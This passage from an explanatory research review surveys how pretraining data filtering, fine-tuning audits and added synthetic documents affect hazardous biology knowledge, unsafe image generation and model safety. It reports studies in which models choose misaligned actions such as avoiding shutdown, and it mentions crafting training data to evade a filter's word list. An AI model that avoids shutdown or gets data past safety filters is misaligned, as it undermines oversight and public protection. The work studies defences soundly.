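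Egler and colleagues also point out that a sufficiently skilled agent can make a harmless model misbehave, so a harmful answer doesn't prove that fine-tuning caused it. Better auditors won't remove this limit. Sending the same request to the original model helps, but fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model easier to manipulate. Newer models would probably detect more attacks than Claude Sonnet 4, but they might also raise more false alarms by making harmless models misbehave.

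### What an audit adds and costs

An audit can detect effects that nobody would predict from the data, because it examines what the model learned. Auditors can also test suspicions that arise from reading the data. If a filter finds a strange but harmless-looking pattern, they can check whether it changed the model's behaviour. With only the filter, developers would have to either remove useful data or ignore the pattern.

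A basic audit, which only read the dataset and sent prompts, took about 24 steps and several minutes. It cost around $1, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tuning jobs in the study. Adding the benchmark and summaries raises the cost, as does repeating the audit to reduce the effect of chance. When the researchers ran ten basic audits and had another agent review the results and investigate further, the detection rate with no false positives rose from 5.6% to 49.4%. At those prices, this would cost at least $10 per job.

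The provider also has to pay for the training before it can audit the result. It can tolerate losing the cost of a $120 job, but not that of a pretraining run. A developer could audit intermediate versions of a model during pretraining, but it would have no safety-trained original to compare them with, and a corpus of trillions of tokens is too large for an agent to read or summarise in the same way. A failed audit also doesn't identify all the samples responsible. The provider of a fine-tuning service can refuse to deploy the model, but a developer who wants to keep the rest of the data has to find which samples to remove.

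## Judging a filter by the model trained on what it let through

Pretraining doesn't start from an existing model that could serve as a baseline, so researchers who want to measure a filter's effect have to train the baseline themselves. They train one model on the unfiltered corpus and another on the filtered corpus, with the same design, settings and number of tokens. Any large difference between the two models should then come from the filter.

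This end-to-end test measures whether the filter reduced the model's harmful capability without reducing its ordinary capability. Researchers may also retrain the filtered and unfiltered models on the subject the filter removed, to see how quickly the filtered one catches up. This matters most to a developer who publishes a model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can retrain the model in the same way.

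The test has the advantage of not requiring labels for the whole corpus. Shilov and colleagues regard getting good labels at scale as the critical difficulty with filtering. The test can also rank filters differently from F1, which gives every document equal weight. Missing a document may matter little if a thousand others contain the same information, but a lot if it is the only source for an important step. A false alarm may not harm the model if the corpus has plenty of similar text. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, adding the classifier with the highest F1 to the filter made the filter worse.

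### A word list with low precision

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text (about 410 million documents), followed by 50 billion tokens of annealing data. Their list of 6,178 terms flagged 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The "strong" filter removed every flagged document from both stages of training. The "weak" filter did the same in pretraining but sent flagged annealing documents to the classifier, which removed about half of them. The researchers repeated some documents for the filtered models so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

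The word list is a poor classifier by the usual measures. Its recall was 98% but its precision was only 44% (F1 0.61) on a labelled test set of mostly scientific papers and rewritten versions of them. Its precision on web pages seems to have been far lower. A language model labelled about 75,000 web documents that the list had flagged, and the published counts imply that it classified only 11% of them as relevant to biological threats. If those labels are right, nearly nine in ten of the documents removed from pretraining were harmless.

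The models trained on the filtered data looked much better than these figures suggest. O'Brien and colleagues tried all four combinations of filters:

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, answers scored separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
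| Word list | List and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| List and classifier | Word list | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

The word list alone gave the lowest average on the two biology tests, 29.9%, compared with 30.4% to 31.0% for the other combinations. These differences are too small to rank the filters, especially since each result comes from a single trained model. But deleting so many harmless documents lowered scores on the general tests by only about half a point, so a developer would have been wrong to reject the word list because of its F1.

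The biology questions come from WMDP, the multiple-choice test that Chen and colleagues also used. They cover published, relatively harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. Many are easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, and three other language models answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly without being given the question. O'Brien and colleagues dropped those 405 from the multiple-choice test. In the other test, the tester never shows the model the options together. The tester calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer and counts the most probable one as its choice.

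The filtered models scored about as well as guessing (25%) when the answers were scored separately, but roughly 10 points higher on multiple choice. Some of that margin may come from skill at eliminating options rather than knowledge of biology. Extra training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice items raised the filtered and unfiltered models' scores by about 2 points each, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain why the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered one.

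### Retraining on the missing subject

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on scientific papers about the missing subject, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers add after training. It scrambles the model's internal activity when the model processes harmful text, but leaves its processing of harmless text unchanged.

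Before any retraining, circuit breaking and filtering worked about equally well. Circuit breaking did better on multiple choice, and filtering did slightly better when answers were scored separately. The filtered models resisted retraining for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Circuit breaking also wore off quickly when the researchers trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, but the same training left the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology unchanged.

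The test was unusually long, since ten earlier studies of this kind had stopped at 3,000 steps or fewer. Even so, a full run took only about 17 hours on two H200 chips, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands more. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain than computing power. Building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, though nobody knows how good the training text would have to be.

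In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), filtering made a 3-billion-parameter model trained on protein sequences worse at predicting laboratory measurements on viral proteins. After both models received the same fine-tuning on viral and non-viral data, the filtered model's rank correlation with the measurements was still 0.063 below the unfiltered model's (95% confidence interval 0.033 to 0.097). When the researchers trained the filtered model on the withheld data before fine-tuning, they could no longer measure a gap. Filtering may therefore protect a model only while the missing data is hard to get.

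*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) re-examined O'Brien and colleagues' models and argues that even removing all the harmful data doesn't guarantee that a model will be slow to relearn it. Developers who publish weights should therefore test tamper resistance directly.

Developers may also be able to increase the amount of training a filtered model needs to recover the removed knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text out of the corpus, then interrupted ordinary pretraining with steps that made the model worse at predicting such text. To predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, the resulting 1-billion-parameter model had to train on over 20 times as many tokens of them as a model that was only filtered. O'Brien and colleagues had less success when they supplemented filtering with documents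 full of false biology. These often raised scores on the hazardous questions, perhaps because they made the model more familiar with the vocabulary.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A model that never learned a fact may still be able to use it if the fact appears in its prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. They asked each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract, so filtering would not stop a model from using hazardous text it found with a search tool.

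Adding circuit breaking to filtering helped models resist giving the right answer even when it was in the prompt, and made them harder to coach with example questions and answers. No combination of defences withstood retraining used together with text supplied in the prompt.

How much this failure matters depends on who supplies the text. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can search for the information doesn't need the model to find it. Their argument is reasonable for a simple fact, but less so for a difficult paper that the model could explain. They also suggest a use for the failure. A provider that keeps its weights private could filter hazardous biology from the training data, then give the model access to a database of that material only when a trusted researcher is using the service.

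### Unsafe images from filtered data

Filtering had a smaller effect in *No Safe Dose*, which tested image generators. The researchers started with 7.94 million synthetic images, and a guard model had labelled 96,000 (1.2%) of them unsafe. They trained the same generator on versions of this dataset with different shares of unsafe images. Each model produced 10,000 images, 9,000 of them from adversarial prompts meant to elicit unsafe content.

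| Unsafe images in the training data | Unsafe outputs, adversarial prompts | Unsafe outputs, safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (filtered) | 18.3% | 1.2% |
| 1.2% (as collected) | 22.8% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 1.0% |
| 9.6% | 29.2% | 0.5% |

Compared with training on the 5% dataset, which the researchers created by duplicating unsafe images, filtering reduced the rate of unsafe outputs under adversarial prompts by about a third, from 28.2% to 18.3%. Compared with training on the data as collected, it reduced the rate by only about a fifth. With safe prompts, the rate was around 1% whatever the training data, so a tester who used only those prompts would have concluded that filtering did nothing. Filtering did not measurably reduce image quality.

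These results give another reason why a filter's recall may not predict its benefit. A filter that caught half the unsafe images in the 9.6% dataset would reduce their share to about 5% and lower the unsafe output rate by one percentage point, whereas removing the last 1.2% lowers it by 4.5 points. The researchers used duplicates to make the two datasets with the highest shares of unsafe images, so the one-point drop might be larger with new images. The benefit also depends on the kind of image removed. The unsafe images in the original dataset raised the overall rate by 4.1 points. Weapons made up 37.5% of those images but accounted for only 0.8 points of the increase, while nudity made up 27.9% and accounted for 1.8 points.

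The researchers investigated why the filtered model still produced unsafe images. Its rate of unsafe images was 16.6% across all 10,000 prompts, including safe ones. The filter might have missed unsafe training images, so they rebuilt the dataset using only images that four guard models all classified as safe. This discarded another 14.7% of the images, but the rate fell only to 13.6%. Synthetic training images didn't explain the problem either, since using real ones raised the rate.

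Part of the remainder comes from the text encoder, which converts a prompt into numbers that the generator can use. The encoder is already trained, so filtering the images doesn't change what it has learned. The rate was 14.7% with CLIP, an ordinary encoder, and 9.6% with a version of CLIP retrained for safety. The researchers attribute much of the rest to the generator's ability to combine elements of safe images into an unsafe one. They reached this explanation largely by elimination and didn't test it directly. If they are right, better filtering can't remove the remaining risk, because each training image is safe.

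Some of the benefit also disappeared after fine-tuning on images that all four guard models classified as safe. The filtered model was still the safest, but its rate rose by 8.7 points to 25.3%, while the rates of the other models trained on about 8 million images rose by 4.4 to 6.0 points.

### Rewriting harmful text instead of removing it

Maini and colleagues found that filtering can make a language model less safe. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures of web text, then taught each one to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which tends to weaken refusals, and measured how often each model complied with harmful requests.

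| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a safety score of 0, the safest | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten text that had scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals based on text that had scored 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| The same, plus articles explaining why such requests are harmful | 23.0% |

Maini and colleagues conclude that a model has to encounter harmful material in some form to learn how to respond to it. The first two rows are weak evidence for this. Keeping only text with a score of 0 is much stricter than removing the worst pages, and it may also remove history, medicine and news that help a model understand a request. The later rows are more useful to a developer, since each addition made the model safer. (For the last row, the paper's chart gives 23.0% but its text gives 20.0%.)

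The safest pretraining mixture did not make the model robust to later mathematics training. Harmful requests succeeded 0.7% of the time before that training and 23.0% of the time after it, a large increase, although Maini and colleagues call it marginal. The model trained on unfiltered text had looked almost as safe before the mathematics training, with a rate of 1.6%, so testers should measure safety again after harmless fine-tuning.

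The best result, in which 8.3% of harmful requests succeeded, came from tagging unsafe text during pretraining and adding a safeguard during text generation. For this safeguard, the software considers several continuations, discards the half most likely to lead to the tag, and chooses among the rest. Adding the tags only during fine-tuning let about 30% of harmful requests succeed. The 8.3% figure depends on the selection step, which someone who downloads the weights can leave out.

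### Knowledge and disposition

O'Brien and colleagues tested two of these 1.7-billion-parameter models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered. The filtered model was only slightly harder to make harmful by fine-tuning, and prompts containing examples of harmful answers were better at getting harmful answers from it than from the unfiltered model. Filtering had given lasting protection against models learning biology, but little against their complying with harmful requests.

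O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that precise knowledge comes from a small part of the corpus, and a model that isn't trained on that part can't easily work it out. A disposition, such as a tendency to insult people or to go along with a harmful request, requires no particular fact, so a model can pick it up from many ordinary texts or from a few examples in a prompt. This hypothesis fits the results so far, though the two sets of models also differed in size, training data and tests.

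Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, provide evidence that filtering can change how a model tends to act. They removed most discussion of AI from the training data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, on the theory that a model learns how AI systems behave partly by reading about them. The filter flagged 9.3% of pretraining documents. They then tested this model and an unfiltered one on scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, such as avoiding a shutdown. The unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%.

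Adding text was far more effective. When Tice and colleagues left the corpus unfiltered but added synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1% of the training data, the rate fell to 9%. The documents described situations like those in the test, which made success easier, but the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on 1,503 questions for which the researchers had written no documents. Filtering the corpus as well made little further difference. These percentages measure which of two written options a model prefers, which may not match what it would do with real tools and a long task.

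Testing models only before safety training can also lead a developer to the wrong conclusion about the data. Adding documents about misaligned AI at first raised the rate of misaligned actions from 45% to 51%. But after all the models had gone through the same safety training, the model trained on those documents chose misaligned actions less often than the one trained on unfiltered data.

### What end-to-end tests cost and leave out

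A classifier can score a labelled test set in minutes, whereas each of O'Brien and colleagues' training runs took about 15,600 GPU hours, or five days on 128 H100 chips. They did the project's pretraining under a $476,000 computing contract. Tice and colleagues put each of their runs at about 20,000 GPU hours. Because each run needs so much computing, researchers can compare a handful of filters but not dozens of thresholds, and they seldom train the same model twice to see how much the results vary by chance. *No Safe Dose* did repeat three of its conditions, and the rates changed by at most 0.4 points.

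Smaller models are easier to train repeatedly but may have little harmful knowledge to lose, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Even O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored only 43% on the harder multiple-choice questions, compared with 65% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a public model of similar size. Rathi and Radford found that filtering had a greater effect on larger models, but this trend might not continue in a model trained with thousands of times more computation.

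Most of the tests also substitute a safer subject for the dangerous one. WMDP measures whether a model knows certain facts, but a model could do badly on it and still help someone plan an experiment or fix one that had failed. Once filtered models score no better than chance, the test also can't show which filter is better.

None of the harmful data in these experiments was written to deceive a filter, and someone who knew O'Brien and colleagues' word list could avoid its terms. A tester could safely measure the effect of such evasion by inventing a harmless subject and adding documents about it to the corpus, some written plainly and some written to evade the filter. The tester would then train a model on what the filter let through and question it about the invented subject to see how much it had learned.
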